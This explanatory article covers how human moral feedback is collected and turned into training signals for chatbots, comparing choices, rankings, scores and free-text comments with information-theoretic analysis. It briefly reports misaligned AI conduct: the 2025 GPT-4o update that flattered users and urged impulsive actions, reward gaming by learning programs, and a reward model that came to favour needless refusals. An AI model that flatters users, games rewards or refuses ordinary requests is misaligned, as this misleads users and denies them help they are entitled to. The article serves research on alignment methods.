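# How to ask people for moral feedback that can train AI systems

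## How does human feedback become a training signal?

Moral feedback is a person's judgement about what an AI system ought to do or say, as opposed to whether its answer is correct. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many kinds of human judgement and use them to change how their systems respond. They can ask for a choice between two answers, a ranking, a score, or a comment in the person's own words. These ways of asking for and recording a judgement are called feedback formats. The format matters because training uses what was recorded, and some formats record more of what the person thought than others.

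### From a judgement to a changed model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that is first trained to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this stage, called pretraining, with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The network's guesses are close to random at first, but they improve as training on a very large volume of text makes small changes to its internal numbers, called weights. After pretraining, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, including insults and bad advice. Developers then adjust it further in a stage called post-training, which uses human judgements.

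In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer writes the formula for the reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula would suit a household robot, and warn that a flawed one is dangerous because programs often find ways to score highly without doing the job. Nobody has a formula for a decent reply to a frightened person, but people can often tell a better reply from a worse one when they see both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements in place of a designer's formula. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a program's goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards.

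*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes the standard procedure for language models. A developer gives the pretrained model a prompt and samples several responses, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In a pairwise comparison, a reviewer reads two of them and marks the one that better meets some criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased. In other versions, the reviewer ranks a larger group of responses or gives each one a score.

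Reviewers cannot read everything a model will write during training, so the developer next fits a reward model, another neural network that takes a response and returns a single number. If a reviewer chose the second response but the reward model scores the first one higher, the fitting procedure shifts the reward model's weights to raise the second score relative to the first. Over many comparisons, it adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers commonly calculate that likelihood with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

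The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the language model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several rewards, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each reward shapes the resulting model. A reviewer's moral judgement is therefore one of several contributions to a response's overall score.

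Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, so that preferred responses become more probable and rejected ones less. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar service, in which customers supply prompts, each with a pair of responses, and mark the preferred one. In constitutional training, people write general rules of behaviour, called principles, and a model judges which of two responses fits a principle better. The model's choices can then replace a reviewer's.

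### One opinion in six formats

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her father has had a biopsy. The clinic told her the result first, and it is cancer. She wants to keep it from him, and she asks for a harmless story to explain the hospital visits and a note asking the clinic to play along. The developer has sampled three responses:

- Response A supplies the story and the note.
- Response B declines, and explains that her father has a right to know.
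- Response C holds off on the story, asks whether her father has ever said how much he would want to know, and offers to help her prepare a conversation with him.

One reviewer, with one opinion about the case, could give any of the following.

| Format | What the reviewer gives |
|---|---|
| Choice | Shown A and B only: "B is better." |
| Ranking | C first, then B, then A |
| Score, 0 to 10 | C: 8, B: 4, A: 3 |
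| Approval | Approves C; disapproves A and B |
| Comment | "Don't help her lie to him, but don't lecture her. She's scared. Find out what he would want." |
| Stated principle | "Do not help to keep from an adult the facts about his own health, unless he has said he would rather not know." |

A developer can feed the first four into the procedure above with little work, since each is already a comparison or a number. A person or program must first interpret the comment and the principle.

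Conitzer and colleagues also allow a reviewer to rank only some of the responses or to give a range, such as "between 7 and 9", instead of an exact score. Reviewers could also judge a whole conversation, a long history with the same user, or a published set of guidelines instead of a single response. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also lists corrections, where a person repairs the output, and implicit feedback, which developers infer from what people do without asking them.

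Written principles can fail to settle a case like this one. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) quoted a principle the company used at the time: "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". A model applying this principle could defend more than one of the three responses, because the daughter already knows the result and wants to hide it from the one person whose privacy is at stake.

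### Moral judgements, and why people differ on them

A reviewer can object to Response A for different reasons. The note to the clinic may name the wrong department, which is a factual error, or it may be stiff and too long, which is a fault of style. The objection is moral if the reviewer thinks the chatbot shouldn't help deceive the father at all, however accurate and well written the note is. A pairwise comparison records all three objections the same way, as a mark against A. Developers often mix such criteria from the start. Anthropic's undated policy on how it trains its models lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy together as criteria by which reviewers evaluate responses.

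The difference matters most when reviewers disagree. If two people give different answers to a sum, at least one has made a mistake, and checking will show who. But two people can agree on every fact about the father's illness and character and still disagree about Response A. One believes a man's illness is his own business before it is anyone else's. The other grew up in a family where children bear such news to spare their parents. A philosopher may insist that one of them is wrong, but the developer has no answer key to check. Evidence can settle some disagreements that look moral but depend on facts, such as whether patients cope worse when they know about their illness, but it would not settle whose decision it is.

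OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. OpenAI thinks a capable model can often do without detailed rules in fields with objective criteria, such as mathematics. But models often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make.

This conflicts with an assumption behind the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues explain that RLHF assumes a single true reward function lies behind the judgements and treats departures from it as noise. That is fair when the departures are slips of attention. With the two reviewers above, however, it means treating a considered conviction as a measurement error and producing a score that may represent neither reviewer's view. Conitzer and colleagues object that a developer who fits one reward model to a varied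 group has already combined their opinions, by a method that is opaque and possibly flawed.

Even a single reviewer's choice doesn't show which value led to it. A preference is a liking for one option over another, while a value is a standing reason that explains many such preferences. Our reviewer might prefer C to A because he thinks the father should decide what he learns about his own body, because he dislikes deceit in any cause, or because he worries about the clinic's legal position. If the father had told his daughter years ago that he would never want to hear such news, a reviewer moved by the father's right to decide might switch to A, but one who dislikes deceit would probably stay with C. A developer who knew only that both reviewers originally preferred C could not have predicted what either would do. Since a trained model has to deal with prompts that no reviewer ever saw, the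 value behind a choice is often more useful to know than the choice itself.

### What the laboratories disclose

Human judgements can serve as training data for current models, or they can change the written document that sets out how a model should behave. AI companies publish some information about both but leave out a good deal.

Much of the recent disclosure about training data comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that this duty aims at transparency about data, particularly for people with copyright or data-protection claims. The official form therefore has headings for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for human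 judgements.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed in July for Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". According to the summary, chats may also be used in training if a user submits feedback through the thumbs and feedback buttons or otherwise agrees. According to a separate Anthropic privacy page, pressing a thumb button once stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and the company uses it without the user's ID attached. The summary does not disclose whether or how a thumbs rating becomes a reward. *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, finds that the summary is mostly high-level and does not list the services that supply user data.

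OpenAI discloses less about judgements in its own filing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, says that interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be used to train the model, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, and mentions data created by experienced professionals. It does not mention ratings or comparisons. Google lists "human-preference data" among the post-training material in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and uses the same phrase in its European summary for Gemma 4. The phrase does not reveal who gave the preferences or what question they were answering. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of company disclosure, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as not disclosed, a category that would include paying people to annotate responses.

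The clearest public account of user feedback in training concerns a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* presents such signals as a way to teach models how to apply the company's written principles. In a later, longer account, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Still, the diagnosis case shows why such data might mislead, since the daughter who gets her cover story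 may well press thumbs-up and her father can't rate the response.

Public opinion influences the written documents more visibly. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI reported in 2026 that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. One of these efforts, *Collective alignment* (2025), surveyed over 1,000 people. OpenAI's staff approve the final text, and the company says the Spec does not fully describe how it trains its models.

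Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution, a set of principles used in training, which it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions advice from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and hopes that an external community will criticise such documents, but it describes no procedure for the public to change the text. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, leaves open whether outside critics will ever have real authority to amend the constitution. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so changing one sentence could affect a great many machine judgements.

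### The question of format

Giving a thumbs up or down, making a comparison and commenting on a published document are very different tasks, and the European filings include no reasons for choosing among them. Conitzer and colleagues asked in 2024 which forms of human feedback are the most natural and useful. They approached the question from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into a collective decision, after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023.

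They set three requirements for feedback. It should be natural to give, informative about people's preferences and values, and something developers can use to align AI systems, that is, to bring the systems' behaviour into line with human values. They thought an open comment box might meet the first two requirements but fail the third, "at least, with current methods".

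## What makes feedback natural, informative and usable, and why do these conflict?

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the requirements with three feedback formats that each fail at least one. The open comment box is a serious proposal, while the other two are deliberately absurd.

Suppose a developer asks reviewers to sort four responses alphabetically. Anyone who can read can do this, and a reward model can learn from the order as it would from any other ranking. But the order has nothing to do with what the reviewers value, and training on it would produce a chatbot whose replies tend to start with letters early in the alphabet. In the other example, people inspect the weights of several neural networks and rank the networks themselves. A developer could use that ranking immediately by keeping the top network. But a large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading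 them whether the model would help a daughter deceive her father, so the rankings would be guesses.

| Format | Natural | Informative | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment box | Yes | Yes | Not with the methods of 2024 |
| Sorting responses alphabetically | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking networks by their weights | No | No | Yes |

Serious candidates for a feedback format, such as rankings and scores, rarely fail a requirement completely. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how well each one meets the requirements, and Conitzer and colleagues do not provide a way to measure this.

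### Measuring each requirement

Ease is the simplest part of naturalness to measure. A developer can time each judgement, count the questions people skip, ask how hard they found the task, and repeat a question a week later to see whether the answer changes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies seven qualities of good feedback, some of which match these measures. It assesses ease by time, fatigue and mental load, and precision by whether a person's judgements are consistent and repeatable. Stability is weak evidence by itself, though, because a reviewer who always picks the response on the left is also perfectly stable.

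Naturalness also depends on how closely the task resembles the way people ordinarily express approval and blame. Someone might tell a friend that she shouldn't have lied to her father, but probably wouldn't give her 3 out of 10. This resemblance is harder to measure, though one rough test is how much instruction newcomers need before their answers mean what the developer thinks they mean. Conitzer and colleagues count alphabetical sorting as natural, but they seem to mean that it is easy, since nobody expresses disapproval that way.

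A format is informative to the extent that the developer learns about the person's values from an answer, not just which response the person prefers.

Usability requires a rule that leads from an answer to a change in the model's weights. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the fitting of a reward model as a case of Bayesian inference, in which evidence makes some hypotheses more credible and others less:

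Pr(φ | D) ∝ Pr(D | R_φ) · Pr(φ)

Here φ is the reward model's weights, R_φ is the scores it gives with those weights, and D is the recorded feedback. Pr(φ) is how plausible the weights were before any feedback arrived. The middle term, called the likelihood, is the probability that people who valued responses as R_φ scores them would have given the feedback D. The Bradley-Terry formula supplies a likelihood for pairwise choices. For comments, a developer would need the probability that a person with given values writes "She's scared. Find out what he would want" rather than any other sentence. Without that probability or some substitute for it, the developer cannot use the comment to update the weights.

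Answers from different people must also be comparable for one reward model to learn from all of them. "B is better than A" means much the same from any two reviewers, but one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

### Capacity and information

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A format with N possible answers can carry at most log2 N bits per answer, and this maximum is called its capacity.

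| Format | Possible answers | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two responses | 2 | 1 |
| Choice with an added "about equal" option | 3 | 1.6 |
| Seven-point score for one response | 7 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 |
| Alphabetical sort of four responses | 24 | 4.6 |

A reviewer can rank four responses in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), because any of the four can come first, any of the remaining three second, and so on. Each ranking determines the results of six pairwise comparisons. It carries fewer than 6 bits because some combinations of those results are impossible. For example, a reviewer who ranks C above B and B above A cannot also rank A above C.

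Comments have a much higher capacity. The comment on the diagnosis case in the previous section has 18 words. If each word came from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 1,000^18 possible strings, giving a capacity of about 180 bits. The true capacity is far lower because nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but it would still exceed that of any format in the table.

Alphabetical sorting has the same capacity as a real ranking and reveals nothing about values. The quantity that separates them is mutual information. In words, it is the developer's uncertainty about an answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the developer already knew the person's values. Whatever is left is the part of the answer that depends on those values. As a formula, with V for the values, Y for the answer and H for uncertainty in bits:

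I(V; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | V)

Anyone who has read the four responses can predict their alphabetical order, so H(Y) is zero and they learn nothing from the reviewer's answer. A developer who hadn't read them would start with 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the order, but knowing the reviewer's values wouldn't reduce it, so the answer would still give no information about those values (4.6 − 4.6 = 0).

The diagnosis case shows that the same question format can yield very different amounts of information. Suppose a developer thinks a reviewer is equally likely to care about the father's right to decide or to simply dislike deceit. Both kinds of reviewer prefer Response C to Response A, so the choice gives the developer no information about which value the reviewer holds. If the father had once asked never to hear such news, only reviewers who care about his right to decide would switch to A. The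 same question would then yield a full bit of information, provided that reviewers always answer in line with their values.

If each kind of reviewer picks the wrong option by mistake one time in ten, H(Y) is still 1, but H(Y | V) rises to 0.47, so the choice yields only 0.53 bits. If they make this mistake half the time, the choice yields nothing. A confusing format can therefore lose most of the information in a choice, even though its capacity is unchanged.

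Counting bits per answer also ignores how long each answer takes. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, showing a reviewer more responses at once can spread the work of understanding a prompt over more judgements, but ranking them takes more mental effort than making a single comparison. Conitzer and colleagues point developers to research on preference elicitation, which studies how best to ask people about their preferences, and on communication complexity, which studies how few bits are needed to communicate something. From that angle, a format that conveys many bits per answer is wasteful if one well-chosen comparison would be enough.

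### Reading any feedback as a choice

The likelihood for a pairwise comparison is easy to write down because the developer knows exactly which options the reviewer chose between. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this approach to feedback formats that do not look like choices. The paper is about robots, whose reward depends on a sequence of movements. For a chatbot, the reward depends on a response instead.

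Their method needs a choice set, which contains everything the person could have done instead, and a grounding function, which translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. Jeon and colleagues then assume that people tend to choose options that stand for better behaviour:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

C is the choice set, c is the option the person chose, ψ is the grounding function, and r is the reward the person assigns to a behaviour. The denominator sums over every option c′ in the set. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. If the set contains two responses and one is worth one point more, the person picks at random when β is 0, picks the better response about 73% of the time when β is 1, and picks it about 95% of the time when β is 3. For two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

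Switching off a robot becomes a comparison in this way. The person could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments showing that people reward and punish a learner relative to what they expected of it, and therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. By the same logic, a user who expects a rude refusal might give a thumbs-up to a polite one she still considers wrong.

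When the feedback is language, the choice set is all the instructions the person might have given, and the grounding function maps each instruction to the behaviours that fit it. Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stood still forever would obey it, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stay put. The formula rules out the literal reading by comparing the instruction with others the speaker could have given. A chatbot could likewise obey "Don't help her lie to him" by ending the conversation, but a reviewer who wanted that could have written "Don't answer her".

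In principle, then, a comment can have a likelihood too. In practice, the developer has to guess which options the person was implicitly choosing from and which behaviours fit the comment. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit choice set directly and that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. They also describe learning which behaviours fit a sentence as a key difficulty. A pairwise comparison avoids both problems because the developer has put both options on the screen. The framework clarifies what using a natural format would require, but developers still have to do that work.

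It also allows a developer to decide which format to request next, by estimating how much information each would provide and subtracting a penalty for demands such as the person's time. Jeon and colleagues tried a version of this, without the penalty, in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations of good behaviour were the best choice early on, when the program knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine adjustment. For a reviewer, the equivalent of a demonstration would be writing the ideal response. The result is at most suggestive for moral feedback, because the reward had only three components and the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

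Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose the format of their feedback. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and would treat it as further evidence. Someone who types a paragraph when they could have clicked a thumbs-down button presumably thought the button inadequate. But people may also choose a format because it is convenient, and a developer who ignored that would read too much into the choice.

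### Questions that are informative and easy

A question can be badly chosen even in a good format. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better seems efficient because a correct answer would rule out half the range, but no owner can see the difference between those speeds.

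A popular method for choosing questions, called volume removal, makes this mistake systematically. It picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this criterion, a choice between two identical options scores at least as high as any other question. The method favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, whether because the robot knows too little or because the person has no basis for choosing.

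They replaced the criterion with mutual information, the same difference as in the formula above. H(Y) is now the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and H(Y | V) is the person's own uncertainty when answering. The difference is largest when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. Two identical options score 1 − 1 = 0. The revised diagnosis case scores 1 − 0 = 1, if reviewers are sure of their answers. Bıyık and colleagues didn't need a separate bonus for easy questions, because people's answers carry little information when they are unsure.

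Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by mutual information and half by a comparison method, and rated how easy each choice had been. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further. The researchers also derived a rule that stops the questioning when the expected information from the best available question is less than the penalty assigned to asking it.

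These small studies of movement were easier than collecting moral feedback in two ways. The researchers chose in advance which features of a movement could matter, so the robot only had to learn how much weight to give each one. They also had participants rank those features before starting, to encourage consistent answers. A developer who asks about the father's diagnosis has no ready-made list of what could matter. If the developer writes one and leaves out "don't lecture a frightened person", no choice of questions will reveal that value.

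The method could also steer developers away from dilemmas. Choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 is hard because the options barely differ, whereas the diagnosis case may be hard because there are strong reasons both to tell the father and to keep quiet. The formula treats both kinds of hesitation as uncertainty in the answer and gives both questions lower scores. This does no harm if easier cases reveal the weights that determine a person's view of a dilemma. If they don't, the developer will have confident answers to other questions but not to dilemmas, where the model most needs guidance.

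### Does naturalness matter in itself?

The work of Bıyık and colleagues suggests that naturalness matters mainly because unnatural formats lose information. People have practised praising, blaming and explaining themselves all their lives, and they may express their values less accurately in a task unlike any of these. On this view, a strange format that lost no more information than a conversation would be just as good for training. Alphabetical sorting also supports this view, since it is easy but still useless as moral feedback.

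Natural feedback can be less informative than less natural feedback. People soften criticism out of politeness, and their praise depends on expectations that the developer usually can't see. People also pass on prejudices along with principles in ordinary moral talk, so feedback that resembles it isn't necessarily good training data.

Naturalness is still worth keeping as a separate requirement for two reasons. Mutual information doesn't account for the effort reviewers spend answering, which is why Bıyık and colleagues had to subtract it separately. Tired or bored reviewers may also skip questions or leave, and the developer learns nothing from the questions they don't answer.

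The calculation also depends on a model of how people answer, which may be wrong. If reviewers using an awkward format consistently prefer the longer response, their answers will be stable and predictable, and a developer who assumes those answers reflect the reviewers' values will overestimate how much information about values they contain. A format close to ordinary moral talk offers some protection, because other people can read an answer and notice when it makes no sense. So even a developer who cares only about information has reason to measure naturalness.

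People may not have settled values for a feedback format to uncover. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values supposedly behind people's inconsistent answers are real, and whether correcting those answers might remove valuable information. They also note that formats may differ in how they affect the people who use them. If reviewers partly work out what they think while answering, V in the formula isn't fixed before the question is asked, and the format helps shape it. An interview that prompts someone to think of the father's wishes could produce a different value from a quick choice between two buttons, and mutual information can't determine which one the developer should have wanted.

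### Why structure costs information

Metz and colleagues trace the conflict to a difference in needs: people benefit from expressive feedback, which lets them convey their goals and knowledge, while a learning system needs input that a program can translate into updates. Kaufmann and colleagues describe similar trade-offs within structured formats. Judging each small step of a program's behaviour gives it much clearer information than judging the whole at once, but people find it tedious. Comparisons are easier to give than ratings and more consistent, but each conveys so little information that a reward model can attribute the preference to the wrong feature of the chosen option.

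The reviewer's comment on the diagnosis case shows what a structured format removes. If the developer shows him only Responses A and B, he picks B, which refuses and explains her father's rights. His choice records his objection to the lie but nothing else from his comment. Worse, it counts in favour of a response that lectures her, which he had opposed.

That loss also makes the answers convenient. If 100 reviewers compare A and B, the developer might find that 63 prefer B, and can fit a reward model to the result the same day. If the reviewers wrote comments instead, each would word theirs differently, and somebody would have to decide whether "don't lecture her" and "be gentle" express the same view, and whether a reviewer who never mentioned the clinic had no objection to deceiving it.

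Structure can also improve feedback. A comparison gives every reviewer the same reference point, whereas someone scoring a single response has to invent a standard and apply it consistently. A well-designed question can bring out views that people wouldn't have volunteered. Few reviewers would think to write what they'd want if the father had once asked never to be told, but that case distinguished respect for his choice from dislike of deceit. Developers can combine formats too, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work that mixes demanding, informative questions with easier ones that yield less information.

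But the timing of the loss is a reason to record more than a click. When a reviewer reduces an opinion to a click, the rest of the opinion never reaches the developer. By a theorem of information theory, no later processing of a recorded answer can increase the information it carries about the person's values. If a developer misreads a comment today, they may still interpret it correctly next year with a better method.

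## Why are free-text comments hard to train on, and has that changed?

In a variant of the diagnosis case, a son wants to keep his mother's cancer from her. Response A again supplies the cover story, Response B refuses and explains the mother's rights, and Response C asks what she would want to know. A reviewer writes of Response B, "This is too preachy, and she has a right to know." Most people would think they understood this comment, but a developer who wants to train a model on it runs into several problems.

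### What the words leave open

The comment that Response B is right about the mother but wrong in tone is hard to train on because it contains no number. Response B might deserve a 3 out of 10 or a 6. Any number would also discard the reason behind it, since a 5 could equally mean that the tone was fine but the view of the mother's rights was wrong. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, although the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

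A comment's meaning also depends on the response it is about. Someone who hadn't read Response B could mistake "she has a right to know" for a second complaint, when the response makes that point.

It can also be unclear how widely a comment applies. When the reviewer complains of preaching, he may mean this answer or chatbots in general. His remark about rights may cover this mother, every patient, or anyone whose family keeps a secret from them. Even remarks about style don't carry over safely from one topic to another. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It describes users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice. A pairwise comparison has the same problem, but a reviewer writing a comment can solve it if he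 thinks to add "in cases like this".

The reviewer's omissions are harder to interpret. He didn't mention the note to the clinic, perhaps because he approves of how Response B dealt with it, or perhaps because he never noticed. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from chatbot users in WildChat, and found no explicit feedback in about 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Developers who treat missing feedback as approval will reward many answers that users gave up on, but discarding those messages loses most of the data.

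Polite people also write things that sound like approval. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small language model practise buying products in a simulated online shop. After each attempt, a simulated customer commented and a separate model read the comment. At night, the shopping model trained on the attempts that the reading model had judged successful. In three of five runs, the reading model mistook one to three polite farewells for praise on the first night. One customer thanked the shopping model "so much for trying to help me" and left, although it had bought them nothing. The next day, the shopping models in these three runs scored between 0 and 3 out of 100. They never recovered, mainly because they had learned not to buy anything.

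Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs with this reader stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. They declined over the following weeks even though few mistakes got through, which Kongsilp attributes to a shortage of usable comments. The model was tiny and the customers were artificial, so a few misread thank-yous might well do little harm to a large chatbot. But a strict reader discards real approval along with politeness, whatever the size of the model.

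Kongsilp also tried a customer-service test in which the customer couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. The reader interpreted the comments correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Moral feedback has the same weakness whenever the commenter doesn't see the consequences for others.

Comments from different people also have no common scale. One reviewer might write "too preachy" because he would cut a single sentence, and another might write the same words because he would never use the chatbot again. People also use numerical scores differently, as the previous section explained, but a printed scale at least gives everyone the same endpoints.

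Finally, whoever interprets the comment may add their own values. An interpreter who believes that families may keep such secrets could treat the tone as the real complaint and the mother's rights as an aside, while one who believes the opposite could read the same sentence as strong support for Response B with a small reservation about style. If the interpreter is a language model, it has leanings on both questions from its earlier training.

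### Translating comments into ratings

Conitzer and colleagues thought comments unusable with the methods of 2024, but they also sketched a way to use them, which needs two models. The first is an interpretation model, which they would build by fine-tuning a language model. It produces a rating:

r = φ(x, Y, f, e, y)

Here x is the prompt, Y is the set of possible responses, f is a list of relevant facts about the reviewer, e is the reviewer's comment, and y is the response to be rated. The output r is the rating this reviewer would presumably give to that response. Given the comment on Response B, the interpretation model might return 2 for Response A, 5 for B and 8 for C. The reviewer never mentioned A or C, so the model would have to infer the low rating for A from "she has a right to know" and the high rating for C from both halves of the sentence.

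The developer then trains a preference model to predict these ratings without the comment:

r = ψ(x, Y, f, y)

Each comment supplies one training example for every response in the set, so the sentence about the mother supplies three. After enough examples, the preference model should be able to estimate how the same reviewer would rate responses to prompts he never commented on, and how a reviewer with different characteristics would rate them. The developer can then use these estimates as rewards, as usual. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to work only for reviewers, prompts and responses similar to those in the training data.

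The preference model takes facts about the reviewer as input so that it can keep different people's opinions separate. The developer can then predict ratings for many kinds of people and combine the predictions by an explicit rule that others can inspect. Without those facts, the model would be an ordinary reward model, which merges everyone's views during training.

Conitzer and colleagues did not test the proposal, and it deals with some of the problems better than others. The interpretation model replaces the missing formula, and it can put comments on a common scale if it has learned how different people express themselves. It has to guess what the reviewer left out. The preference model receives only the ratings, not words such as "she has a right to know", so it has to infer how widely a remark applies from ratings across many prompts. The proposal also doesn't specify where the correct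 ratings for training the interpretation model would come from. The obvious source is people who both comment and give scores, but their scores would bring back the differences of scale. Since a single model interprets every comment, any bias in that model affects them all.

Peng and colleagues have since built something close to this, though without the facts about each reviewer. They used gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral level left about 186,000 examples. They then trained a reward model to predict the level from the conversation and the response, without the follow-up message.

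The result compared well with reward models that other developers had trained on conventional preference pairs. On a set of hard comparisons designed to detect models that are misled by style or length, the larger of the two versions picked the better response 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight other models. On RewardBench, another common test, the larger version scored 86.0%, while four of the other models scored above 93%. So developers can now train a usable reward model on ordinary people's comments by using a language model to interpret them.

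The same experiment also provides the clearest measurement of how much an interpreter's judgement matters. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check whether each refusal had been justified, and it overrode about 572 complaints on those grounds, roughly 0.3% of the final data. They then trained a second reward model without this step:

| Smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons | With the 572 corrections | Without them |
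|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request, refusal counts as better | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary request, helpful answer counts as better | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues present the corrections as removing noise and stress the gain in the first row. But the second row shows a loss of 25 points, because the corrected model was much more likely to prefer a needless refusal. Few people would side with a user who complains that a chatbot wouldn't help him poison someone. The son who receives Response B was also refused, though, and a developer would want to learn from moral feedback whether he has a fair complaint. If the interpreter decides that beforehand, the developer learns only the interpreter's opinion.

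### Training on the comment itself

Other methods use the comment to change the language model without first turning the comment into a rating. This idea is older than the 2024 proposal. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to summarise texts. The model wrote a summary, a person commented on it, and the model revised the summary in response. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on revisions so that it would write better summaries without feedback. They report that it reached roughly human-level summarisation with only 100 samples of human feedback. On a simpler task, removing particular words from a text, only the largest models they tried, with 175 billion parameters, followed the feedback accurately.

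In a follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues found that training on revisions alone worked better than training on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were higher quality. They suggest that text similar to the model's own is easier for it to imitate. In this version, they reached roughly human level by combining the comments with yes-or-no feedback.

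Comments by real people could therefore already train a model, at least for summaries, when Conitzer and colleagues wrote that they couldn't. But summaries are an easy case, because anyone can check one against the original text, and a comment that it left out the main point also shows how to fix it. A moral comment such as "She has a right to know" doesn't show how a model should word a reply to her son.

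#### Responses that would earn a given comment

Luo and colleagues trained a "feedback-conditional policy", where "policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses what to do. The developer collects prompts, responses and comments on those responses, then trains the model to produce each response when given its prompt and comment. From the example about the mother, the model would learn that "too preachy, and she has a right to know" goes with a refusal that lectures. When the model is in use, the developer puts a favourable comment, such as "honest about her rights and kind to him", before the prompt, and the model writes a response likely to earn that comment.

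Bayes' rule describes what the trained model should approximate:

P(response | prompt, comment) ∝ P(response | prompt) × P(comment | prompt, response)

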